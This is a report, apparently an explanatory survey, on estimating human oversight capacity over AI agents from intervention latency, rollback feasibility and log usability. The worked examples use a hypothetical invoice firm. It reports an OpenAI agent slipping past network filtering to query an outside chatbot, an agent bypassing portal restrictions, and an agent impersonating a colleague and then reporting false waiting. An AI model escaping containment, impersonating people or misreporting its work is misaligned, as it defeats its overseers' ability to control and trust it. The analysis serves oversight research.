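# Measuring Human Oversight Capacity from Operational Proxies

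## What oversight capacity is and why it has to be inferred

Human oversight capacity is the ability of people and organisations to understand what an AI system is doing and to stop or correct it in time. Firms that deploy AI, their auditors and their regulators all have reason to ask how much of it a deployment has. Nobody can observe this capacity directly, so people estimate it from what an operations team can record, such as how quickly someone can halt the system, how much of its work they can undo and what its logs contain. Judging how well these records support conclusions about the capacity itself is a measurement problem, similar to those psychologists face with intelligence and economists face with the quality of institutions.

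A firm might have six employees overseeing two hundred AI agents that handle supplier invoices. The agents match invoices to orders, update suppliers' bank details and release payments. The firm has a stop button that halts every agent, a rollback tool that restores the payment database to an earlier state, and full logs of what each agent did. Its board asks whether the six employees would catch a serious error, such as agents paying into accounts supplied by a fraudster, and correct it before the loss grew large.

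The list of tools does not show whether oversight would work. Someone would have to be reading the logs, notice that a run of changed account numbers is odd, and be willing to halt all payments on a Friday evening. The rollback tool would restore the database but would not bring back money that had left the bank. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says more generally that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for AI agents, particularly where their actions are irreversible.

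### Capacity, achieved oversight and demand

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides useful vocabulary for the board's question. The paper is about companies that use AI to do AI research. Under its definition, an actor has oversight of a process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-generated outputs for errors. The paper then distinguishes four quantities.

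- *Oversight capacity* is the ability to achieve oversight. It includes the ability to understand the process, which takes expertise, and the resources for exercising control, such as staff time and monitoring tools.
- *Oversight achieved* is the oversight that people actually exercise.
- *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs. It rises with the AI's error rate, the volume of work and the stakes of each decision.
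- The *oversight gap* is demand minus oversight achieved.

Nothing in these definitions depends on the process being research, and they extend to the invoice firm once "the process" means paying suppliers.

Capacity limits how much oversight an organisation can achieve, but it is not part of the subtraction, and an organisation can sit well below the limit. Chan and colleagues name financial cost and negligence as reasons to forgo available oversight. The six employees at the invoice firm may be able to spot a bad batch of payments, but their manager has them answering suppliers' emails, so nobody opens the logs for weeks at a time. Capacity is then high, oversight achieved is close to zero, and the gap is wide. A firm can also use all its capacity and still fall behind because its agents' workload has doubled.

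Demand is the most difficult of the four quantities because oversight costs money and slows work, and people disagree about how much of either to accept. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand rather than its absolute level. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a group of lawyers at a 2025 research seminar reached a similar view, that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. An absolute figure for the gap therefore depends on someone's tolerance for risk. Capacity has this problem less than demand does, but still to some degree, since what counts as "in time" depends on how fast the harm grows.

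Automation can also move these quantities in opposite directions at once. Agents leave logs and intermediate reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and they free staff to review by taking over routine tasks. But staff who no longer do the work lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors, and agents produce more work per hour for them to check. A firm therefore cannot tell whether its gap has widened or narrowed just from knowing that it has automated more.

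Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" more narrowly, for review after the fact or for policy and governance. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs, so pressing the stop button counts as control and going through last week's logs counts as oversight. They have a point that laws which blur the two impose vague duties, but the invoice firm's board is asking about both, so the broad sense fits its question better.

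### What overseers need before they can act

"The ability to achieve oversight" is still too coarse to measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the same 2025 seminar, divides oversight into two activities, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring is a signal detection task in which the overseer searches a stream of information for cues that something is wrong, and evidence accumulates until it warrants action. The framework gives three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervening.

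| Precondition | Question | How it might fail at the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Do the overseers have the right information, and soon enough? | Logs arrive the next morning, after the payments have cleared |
| Information detection | Can they notice the cues that matter? | The changed account numbers sit among forty thousand routine entries |
| Information interpretation | Do they read the cues correctly? | A clerk sees the changes and assumes some suppliers have switched banks |
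| Oversight capability | Are they able to act? | Only the finance director may halt payments, and the director is on a plane |
| Intervention feasibility | Is an intervention available and workable here? | The only stop halts all two hundred agents and every payment due that day |

For Gaube and colleagues, oversight capability includes permission, skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation, and coordination where several people share the duty. Feasibility covers the effort and resources needed to intervene and the damage a mistaken intervention could do. Here, "capability" is only one of the five preconditions that "capacity" covers.

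The firm's inventory covers only part of this table. Its logs support information availability, and its stop button and rollback tool support intervention feasibility. Detection, interpretation and capability depend mostly on the six employees, and the board can infer almost nothing about these three conditions from the fact that the firm owns the tools. Since the conditions in the table are preconditions, a failure in one can be enough to make the rest ineffective.

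Motives matter too, and Langer and colleagues emphasize them more. Their conditions for effective oversight are epistemic access, causal power, self-control and "fitting intentions". An overseer whose bonus depends on invoices cleared per day can have good information and the ability to stop payments, and still approve them without proper scrutiny.

### Constructs, latent variables and proxies

Physical fitness is a construct, a property that a theory defines and that nobody observes directly. A doctor infers it from indicators, which are observable quantities such as resting pulse or the time a patient takes to run two kilometres. "Proxy" is a plainer word for indicator. A statistician with these measurements for a thousand people might fit a model with a latent variable, an extra variable that is absent from the data and stands for fitness.

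Indicators can mislead. A low pulse suggests fitness, but beta blockers also lower the pulse of people who have not exercised in years. Pulse is a reflective indicator because it is an effect of fitness, while weekly hours of training are a formative indicator because they help cause it. Which statistical methods make sense depends on the kind of indicator.

Oversight capacity is a construct in this sense, with stopping time, rollback and logs among its proxies. Naming it does not show that these proxies reflect one coherent quantity. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reviews tests of how competently individuals use generative AI. It treats a related idea, competence in operating AI agents, as a hypothesis for test developers rather than an established latent variable. Oversight capacity should also be treated as a hypothesis.

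Oversight capacity is also harder to observe than fitness, because it shows only when something goes wrong, and serious errors are rare. A year without serious errors at the invoice firm could mean that its six overseers are excellent or that they have stopped checking. Performance on ordinary days also doesn't predict performance on a bad day very well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates an old finding that human oversight matters most in rare events and in situations that demand deep familiarity, and that automation leaves people least prepared for these.

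Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics and mark which quantities each one tracks. They mark only three as tracking capacity: experiments in which an AI system tries to subvert the work and the organisation's oversight systems try to catch it, staff surveys about how far AI helps with oversight tasks, and the number and performance of researchers. They class three other metrics as operational (time tracking, reviews of defects, and counts of subversion incidents) and mark none of these as tracking capacity. The markings are judgements rather than test results, and the list has no entry for stopping time or rollback. Still, they suggest that capacity is hard to measure directly from records of daily work.

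### Why records of use mislead

The override rate, the share of an AI system's outputs that human reviewers reject or change, shows the difficulty well. It is easy to collect, and it looks like evidence of people doing their job. But it mixes three things. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake, then

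override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose two firms each record 20 overrides per 1,000 payments. At the first, the agents got 20 payments wrong, and reviewers caught 18 of these errors and blocked 2 good payments. At the second, the agents got 100 wrong, and reviewers also caught 18 and blocked 2 good payments. The first firm therefore let 2 errors through, and the second let through 82. A low override rate can mean a good system or an inattentive reviewer, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

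High correction rates are no easier to interpret. A rise could mean that the model got worse, or that the reviewer became more alert or just more nervous. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and calls for reviewing individual cases alongside the numbers. Approvals are probably the most informative cases, because they contain the missed errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping, which would at least let the second firm estimate its 82 missed errors.

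Inattentive review happens in practice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Active reviewers can also miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 participants overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied considerably. Activity logs or a questionnaire would have suggested diligent oversight. The study concludes that none of activity, confidence or final correctness is enough on its own to show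 whether a person is really overseeing an agent. The sample is small, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. These limits make it uncertain how often oversight fails this way at work, but they do little to support the proxies, since a measure that misleads under controlled conditions is unlikely to be more reliable in an office.

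### Who wants a measure

Chan and colleagues mention two groups that could use a measure of oversight capacity: companies that need to know whether human review is keeping pace with AI output, and policymakers who must decide whether to mandate minimum levels of human involvement.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in May 2026 that governments mostly check whether organisations have published principles or completed risk assessments, and seldom check whether such steps reduce harm. Horton (2026) describes the institute's report in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, and also records a warning, relevant to any oversight score, that decisions about what to measure "reflect societal priorities and values".

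The most specific source of demand is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The consolidated text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. The provider must supply it in such a way that the overseers are "enabled", as appropriate and proportionate,

- to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
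- to remain aware of automation bias;
- to interpret its output correctly;
- to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene, or to halt it in a safe state through a stop button or something similar.

Almost all of this describes capacity. The list concerns what overseers are able to do, and a firm could satisfy much of it with overseers who never intervene. Demand enters through a separate clause, under which the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Article sets no number for any of it: no maximum stopping time, no minimum detection rate. (The Act's duties to keep logs are separate.)

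Article 14 does not apply yet. The 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, moved its start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The technical standards that might make "effectively overseen" testable are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The invoice firm's agents probably fall outside the high-risk classes, but a firm with high-risk systems would have little official guidance on how to show that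 its overseers can do what the list requires.

Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and that individual overseers may then become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or managers. A reassuring but unfounded score for oversight capacity would make both problems worse.

### The unit of measurement

The sensible unit to score is one deployment together with its overseers. The AI model alone is too narrow a unit because one firm may supervise it closely while another doesn't supervise it at all. A person's skill is also too narrow, since a skilled reviewer without authority cannot stop anything. The whole firm is too broad because the invoice agents and a recruitment tool may have different staff, different stop procedures and very different consequences.

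Gaube and colleagues draw the boundary in much the same place. Their framework has a task layer, which contains the work, the AI system, its users and the rules they work under, and an oversight layer, which contains the people who watch the task layer, their tools and their organisation. People are placed in layers by role, so the same employee can appear in both. Besides the person at the screen, oversight can also include compliance officers and developers who watch for drift over weeks. They count as part of the unit when they can change how this deployment runs.

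The boundary of the system being scored is partly a choice. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with human quality control, which a manager can describe as two systems, one checking the other, or as a single system that includes a person. For the invoice firm, the unit would be the two hundred agents, the permissions and payment systems they act through, the six overseers with their screens and procedures, and anyone else who can halt or reverse a payment. If the six also watch other agents, the record should include that workload, because it takes attention away from these two hundred. The score also needs a date, because a new model, or the departure of the one employee who understood the bank-details process, can change the capacity overnight while every tool on the inventory stays the same.

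## Intervention latency: how long it takes a person to stop or correct a system

Intervention latency is the time from the start of a fault until a human intervention takes effect. At the invoice firm, it runs from an agent's first payment into a fraudster's account until no agent is still making such payments. Latency is an attractive proxy because it can be measured in minutes and because oversight capacity depends partly on acting in time. But the total doesn't show which part of the interval was slow, and it means little without knowing how much time was available.

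### Six stages

A fault first has to appear in data the overseers can see. Someone then has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do, and act. Finally, the action has to take effect.

| Stage | Ends when | Depends mostly on | How to time it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The bad payment appears in a log or on a screen | Machinery | Compare the time of the payment with the time its log entry became readable |
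| Noticing | An overseer realises that something may be wrong | Both | Time the acknowledgement of an alert; without an alert, ask afterwards or run a drill |
| Understanding | The overseer knows enough to choose a response | People | Reconstruct it from messages and searches, or have overseers say so during a drill |
| Deciding | Someone with authority chooses to intervene | People | Take the time from a written approval, if there is one |
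| Acting | The order enters the system | People | Take the time of the click or command from the log |
| Taking effect | The last affected agent stops, or the correction is in place | Machinery | Find the last bad payment after the order |

The stages of an intervention that are easiest to time are mostly the ones that provide the least information about the overseers. Machine steps are easy to time because they leave timestamps. It is harder to time how long people take to understand a problem and decide what to do, because this happens in their heads and in conversations.

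The order of the stages isn't fixed. A cautious clerk may halt the payments first and find out what is wrong afterwards, which makes sense when a halt causes little disruption. A firm can add the average durations of the stages to get the average latency, but it can't get the median latency by adding their medians.

The measured latency also depends on the kind of intervention the firm times. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions by the mental effort they need and uses a self-parking car as an example. Pausing the car while small children go past takes the driver little effort. Taking over the parking takes much more, because the driver then reassesses the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. At the invoice firm, halting the agents might take a minute, while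 correcting three hundred altered bank records, or paying suppliers by hand until the agents can safely restart, might take days. A firm that reports its latency should say whether it timed the stop or the correction.

Researchers on automated driving study a similar delay called takeover time, usually measured from the car's request for help to the driver's first steering or braking. Because it starts at the request, it leaves out the time a driver would need to notice the problem unaided. A first touch of the brake also doesn't show that the driver is back in control. Gaube and colleagues stress that a safe handover needs situational awareness, an accurate picture of what is going on. Someone overseeing invoice agents has to build that picture from logs rather than by looking at the road, so takeover times from driving are probably a poor guide to how quickly they can intervene.

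### What a 35-second stop covers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026). A monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests a model run, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. The delay occurs because the permission check uses a cache, so a job can briefly keep its old permission. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects such requests by default. The Japanese 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that the stop works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own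 programs.

All of this is good engineering, but it addresses only one stage, taking effect. It is slightly unclear when the clock starts. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises a halt "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene", which would include the acting stage, but 凤凰网 counts from the moment Control Room receives the instruction. The difference hardly matters when software sends the order, but it could matter a lot when a tired engineer must first find the right job among thousands. On either reading, the 35 seconds exclude recording, noticing, understanding and deciding. The figure also applies only to model output. Refusing a job's requests prevents the model from producing anything more for that job, but does not by itself end a program that an agent has already started.

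An incident two months earlier shows how long the other stages can take. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training environment found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and a person had to shut it down roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

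The latency was about 2 hours 42 minutes from the first successful query, and recording and noticing took only 15 minutes of that. If someone had ordered a halt when they acknowledged the alert, and the halt had taken 35 seconds to work, the whole interval would have been under 16 minutes. But if staff spent most of those hours working out what was happening and who should end the run, a faster halt mechanism would have saved almost nothing.

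Automatic halts skip the human stages when they work. Timing them separately makes sense because their latency measures how well the machinery works, and human latency matters most when automatic halts fail.

### The time available before harm

Sixteen minutes could be excellent or useless, depending on how fast the harm grows. Let *T* be the latency and *W* the time available before harm, both counted from the start of the fault. The useful quantity is the probability that the intervention takes effect in time:

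P(*T* ≤ *W*)

Losses usually build up gradually, so *W* needs a threshold. Suppose the invoice firm's board will tolerate a loss of up to €20,000 from any one fault, and each affected agent misdirects €100 a minute. If a fault affects 20 agents, losses reach the limit after 10 minutes, so *W* is 10 minutes.

Suppose also that the firm's latencies follow a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of *T* follows a bell curve. This is a common assumption for durations, because it rules out negative times and allows for a few very long ones. Let the median be 5 minutes, and let σ, the standard deviation of ln *T*, be 1.5. The mean is then

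5 × exp(1.5² / 2) ≈ 15.4 minutes

and the probability of missing the 10-minute window is

P(*T* > 10) = 1 − Φ(ln(10/5) / 1.5) ≈ 1 − Φ(0.462) ≈ 0.32

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *x*. The overseers therefore miss the window in about 32% of cases. Someone who saw only the median, which is half the window, would think the firm was safe. Someone who saw only the mean, which is half as long again as the window, might think it hopeless.

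How often the same overseers intervene in time depends heavily on *W*. If the fault affects only 2 agents, *W* is 100 minutes and they fail to intervene in time about 2% of the time. If the fault affects all 200, *W* is 1 minute and they fail about 86% of the time. A firm that deploys more agents can therefore lose the ability to intervene in time even if its overseers respond as quickly as before.

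Consistency matters as well as speed. Another team with a slower median of 7 minutes but a σ of 0.5 would miss the 10-minute window only 24% of the time, because it would have far fewer very slow responses.

*W* varies from fault to fault and may be related to *T*, so a firm has to compare the two case by case. A fraudster might well choose a Friday evening, when the overseers are slowest, and move the money as quickly as possible. Comparing the average *T* with the average *W* would miss such cases.

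For some faults *W* is very long. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone halts or overrides individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers look across many cases for problems such as drift and then retrain or redesign the system. Three weeks might be quick enough to correct a slow drift in the order in which agents pay suppliers, but it would be far too slow for fraud. A firm should therefore estimate P(*T* ≤ *W*) separately for each kind of fault it worries about, and state the threshold it used.

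### Why averages are a poor test of improvement

Engineers who keep large online services running have long tracked averages such as mean time to recovery (MTTR) and mean time to mitigation (MTTM). Managers sometimes use them to judge whether a new tool or process has helped. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report Google published in 2021, Davidovič tested this practice with statistical analysis and a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random outcomes and counts how often each result occurs. Davidovič concluded that both averages are poorly suited to making decisions or analysing trends in incidents.

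The invoice firm shows how an average can fail in this way. Suppose the firm buys a tool that shortens every intervention by 10%, and it compares 100 interventions before the purchase with 100 after. The true mean falls from 15.4 minutes to 13.9. But with σ at 1.5, a few very slow cases dominate each average, and the standard error of a mean from 100 cases is about 4.5 minutes. The recorded average therefore has roughly a 40% chance of going up. Bringing that chance down to 5% would take about 4,000 interventions in each period, and few firms could survive that many serious faults.

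Measuring the share of interventions completed within the window is only slightly better here. The tool lowers the true miss rate from about 32% to 30%, but with 100 cases in each period, the recorded miss rate would still rise about 35% of the time. P(*T* ≤ *W*) is a better target because it is what the board asked about, but small samples still make the estimate unreliable. Drills can supply more cases, provided that the overseers don't know they are coming. Even then, a firm should publish its number of cases and a margin of error, and it should be cautious about treating one good quarter as evidence of improvement.

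### How the number deceives

The most serious distortion comes from faults that nobody ever detects. They have no end time, so they drop out of the average. The two firms compared earlier each caught 18 wrong payments, out of 20 at one firm and 100 at the other. If their catches followed the log-normal distribution above, both would report the same median, the same mean and the same 68% of interventions inside a 10-minute window. With *d* again standing for the share of faults that someone catches, the figure over all faults is

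P(*T* ≤ *W*) = *d* × P(*T* ≤ *W*, given that someone catches the fault)

which is 61% for the first firm and 12% for the second.

One remedy is to treat an undetected fault as having an infinite *T*. The mean is then infinite, but P(*T* ≤ *W*) has a definite value, which is another reason to prefer it. The firm still has to estimate *d*, for instance by auditing a sample of approved payments or by planting known, harmless errors (seeded faults).

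If a firm leaves undetected faults out of its mean latency, the mean can rise when the firm gets better at detecting them. Suppose it has 100 recorded interventions with a mean of 15.4 minutes, and a new audit finds 10 more faults, each 30 days old. The mean rises to almost three days, which gives a manager with a latency target an incentive to cancel the audit.

The choice of timestamps can also mislead. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an agent that bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and says the authorities learned of it only in September. That interval measures the delay in notification. It can't be used to estimate intervention latency, because OpenAI may or may not have noticed and stopped the agent long before it told anyone.

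Fast approvals can also make oversight look faster than it is. Many firms could easily measure how long a reviewer takes to respond to an agent's request, but most responses are approvals. If a reviewer approves 980 payments in 5 seconds each and blocks 20 after 10 minutes each, the average response time is about 17 seconds, and approving payments without reading them would lower it further. Whether anyone can check an invoice properly in 5 seconds depends on the reviewer's attention and workload, which response times do not measure. To measure intervention latency, the firm should count only faults and time each one until someone corrects it.

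A team can also achieve a high P(*T* ≤ *W*) by halting everything at the first odd sign. Herrmann mentions that newly installed systems for predicting equipment failure often raise false alarms, which would lead to needless repairs if staff acted on every one. At the invoice firm, each needless halt leaves suppliers unpaid, so a report of latency should also give the share of halts that stopped sound work. After enough needless halts, a manager will probably take the stop button away from the clerks and return the decision to the finance director on the plane.

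## Rollback and logs: what can be undone and what can be known

A slow intervention may do little harm if the firm can reverse what its agents did in the meantime. Rollback feasibility is the share of a system's effects that someone can undo within a stated time and at a stated cost. Firms can easily overestimate it, because most rollback tools restore records, and much of the harm an agent can do lies outside them.

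### Restoring records and undoing effects

Restoring the invoice firm's database can't recover money that has left the bank or recall a supplier's contract that an agent has emailed to a fraudster.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring exactly what an agent changed. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever does the restoring must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A good log can satisfy the first condition, but it can't ensure the other two. For example, recovering a payment may require a bank to return the money, and a stranger may already have read an email the agent sent.

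They sort agents' actions into five classes and apply the classes to 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. The examples from the invoice firm are illustrations.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Example at the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing | 333 | Reading an invoice |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | Editing a draft payment |
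| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 18 | Placing an order that the supplier will cancel for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | Paying the wrong supplier, who must agree to return the money |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 | Emailing a supplier's contract to a stranger |

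Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are labelled "irreversible". This is a count of tools, so it doesn't show how often agents take irreversible actions. The labels are drafts that the authors wrote with AI assistance. When one author rated 148 of the tools, again with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The 57% is therefore very rough, but a firm would be unwise to assume that its agents' actions are reversible until someone has checked.

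Toolmakers' labels need checking. Tools can carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", but when Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes, the results differed from the draft labels for 118 of 481 tools. Actions with the same name can also differ in whether they can be undone. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

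### Measuring rollback

Suppose the invoice firm's agents have altered the bank details of 300 suppliers, made 40 payments totalling €180,000 to fraudulent accounts, and emailed 10 contracts to the fraudster. The firm restores all 300 records in 20 minutes. Its bank recovers 10 of the payments, totalling €45,000, after three weeks, but nobody can retrieve the contracts.

The firm has reversed 310 of 350 effects, so the *share reversed* is 89%, but it has recovered only 25% of the money. The share gives a harmless record as much weight as a large payment, so a firm should report it separately for each kind of effect or weight each effect by the harm it could cause.

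The *time to restore* is 20 minutes for the firm's records and three weeks for its money. The *residual cost* is what remains after the repair, which is €135,000, the staff's hours, any bank fees, and any harm the fraudster does with the contracts.

The *state lost* is the legitimate work that a restore wipes out. If the firm copies its database every *B* hours and faults start at random times, the last clean copy is on average *B*/2 hours old when a fault starts. If *R* is the number of hours from the start of the fault to the restore, then

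average state lost = *B*/2 + *R*

Rollback recovers less work the longer a fault goes unnoticed. If a firm makes nightly backups and restores the latest one an hour after a fault begins, it loses 13 hours of work on average. If nobody notices the fault for 30 days, the firm loses more than a month of work, and if it deletes backups after two weeks, it has no clean one left.

A more selective repair can avoid some of this loss. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a legitimate edit, then tried to undo only the agent's work. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the legitimate edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the legitimate one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for someone to resolve.

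They found a similar problem in a database, where an agent created a table, a later writer added a row to it, and the undo command deleted both. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared the two states would have recorded a success. A useful test has to check that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

### How well agents repair their own errors

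Two benchmarks from late 2026 suggest that a firm with two hundred agents and six overseers shouldn't count on the agents to do the repairs, though it will be tempted to.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) studies a fault in which an action succeeds but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent can't tell whether, say, a payment went through. It runs each task with and without the fault, in 2,880 matched pairs. Agents completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault. In the pairs where they did so, they completed only 46.7% of the tasks with the fault. Agents that simply retried duplicated an effect, such as a charge, in 53% of trials.

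The agents' recovery depended heavily on the software receiving their requests. Adding idempotency keys, labels that let a server recognise and ignore repeated requests, raised recovery on a wire-transfer task from 65% to 100%. The keys did not prevent duplicates on servers that don't check them. The main study used two small, older models, so its failure rates probably overstate those of current agents, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between competence and recovery in newer commercial models.

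In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restored the situation just after each of 129 errors that agents had made on their own, and had 12 models continue from there. A complete recovery meant correcting the error, finishing the task and leaving protected data intact. Where there was a simulated user, the agent also had to meet further requirements, such as telling the user about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with guidance on how to make the repair. Telling models that an error had occurred, or where it was, made little difference to most of them.

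Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of these errors were impossible to fix and found no fix for another 57. Even on errors with a demonstrated fix, the best model with guidance recovered only 54% of the time in the two environments where they tested it.

Completing a task is weak evidence that an agent has corrected its own errors. In one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

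The benchmark also provides evidence about how much a stop button can achieve. Dokme and colleagues went through 30 recorded runs step by step to see when errors became impossible to correct. They could identify the exact moment for nine errors, all of which became uncorrectable as soon as the agent took the erroneous action. Stopping the agent a minute later would not have made those nine correctable, although 14 others could still be fixed at the end of the run.

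Both benchmarks test agents in simulated settings, without a human overseer who has administrator rights and can call the bank, so they don't measure how much a firm could undo with its staff's help.

Restarting an agent from an earlier point has limits too. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 95 failed runs. It judged that this would have been enough in 35. In 56, it placed the fault in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. No human has checked these judgements, so the split is provisional. Still, someone needs an agent's logs to find out why it went wrong before restarting it.

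### What makes a log usable

Log availability is the extent to which complete, timely and usable records of a system's actions reach the people who need them. The invoice firm's "full logs" could fall short in at least seven ways.

| Dimension | What the firm could measure | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Share of agents' actions that leave any entry | The agents' email service keeps no log |
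| Completeness | Share of entries with every field needed to reconstruct the action | Entries give the new account number but not the old one |
| Integrity | Share of entries that match an independent record, such as a bank statement | An agent can edit its own log |
| Delay | Time from an action to a readable entry | Entries arrive in an overnight batch |
| Retention | Age of the oldest entries still available | The firm deletes logs after 30 days, and a supplier complains after 60 |
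| Access | Time an overseer needs to open the log | Only the IT department has permission |
| Readability | Time a reviewer needs to answer a set question correctly | Hundreds of different changes all appear as "profile updated" |

A log can do well on the first six of these and still be useless to a reviewer in a hurry. Suppose the agents produce 40,000 entries a day and a person needs 5 seconds to read one. Reading them all takes about 56 hours, but the six overseers have only 48 hours between them in an eight-hour day. In the 10-minute window from the earlier fraud example, they can read 720 entries in total. If a single entry reveals the fault and they read in random order, they have a 1.8% chance of finding it.

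A search for changed account numbers might return 300 entries, which the six could read in just over 4 minutes. But that works only if the log stores account changes in a searchable field and someone thinks to search for them.

Wang and colleagues describe a case that shows how hard it can be to know what to look for in a log. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The log of 201 events contains all of this, but a reviewer who opened it near the end would see only an agent waiting for an answer and have to go back a long way to find the renamed account.

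Wang and colleagues found that 68 of the 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. Human reviewers may do better or worse than these agents, but the result shows that evidence can be in the record and still go unused. Wang and colleagues excluded seven records of more than 200,000 characters, reasoning that neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass.

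### Proof drills

One way to test logs is to make people use them. In March 2026, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposed a "proof drill" in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. An examiner picks one recent case in which AI influenced the outcome, and the organisation has to assemble a file on it that an independent reviewer can check from start to finish. The file needs four kinds of record. For a payment at the invoice firm, these would be

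- the invoice, what the agent did with it and any human edits, all with timestamps;
- the model version, instructions and settings in force that day, with approvals for any important changes to them;
- the information that shaped the outcome and where it came from, such as the email that asked for a new account number;
- who was responsible for review, what checks they made, and what changed afterwards and why.

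Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a possible starting point for some kinds of work and says the window should depend on the risk. An organisation that can't produce the file in time has found a weakness that someone should fix and test again, but the failure alone doesn't mean it did anything wrong.

The drill is better than asking whether logs exist because it tests most of the dimensions in the table at once. But a single drill is weak evidence. A firm that can't reconstruct 10% of its cases still has a 90% chance of passing on one case picked at random, and a 35% chance of passing on all ten if ten are picked. The chance of passing falls below 5% only with 29 or more cases. Bouzoukas gives no results from actual drills, only a hypothetical example of a firm that handles customer complaints, so it is unclear how often organisations would pass.

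The drill is also easier for the reviewer than a live incident, because the examiner has already chosen the case. A firm could pass every time even if its logs were far too slow to help stop a fraud. The firm could add a harder version in which overseers start from a symptom, such as a supplier's report that a payment never arrived, and have to find the cause before harm would occur.

### Legal duties and the European standard

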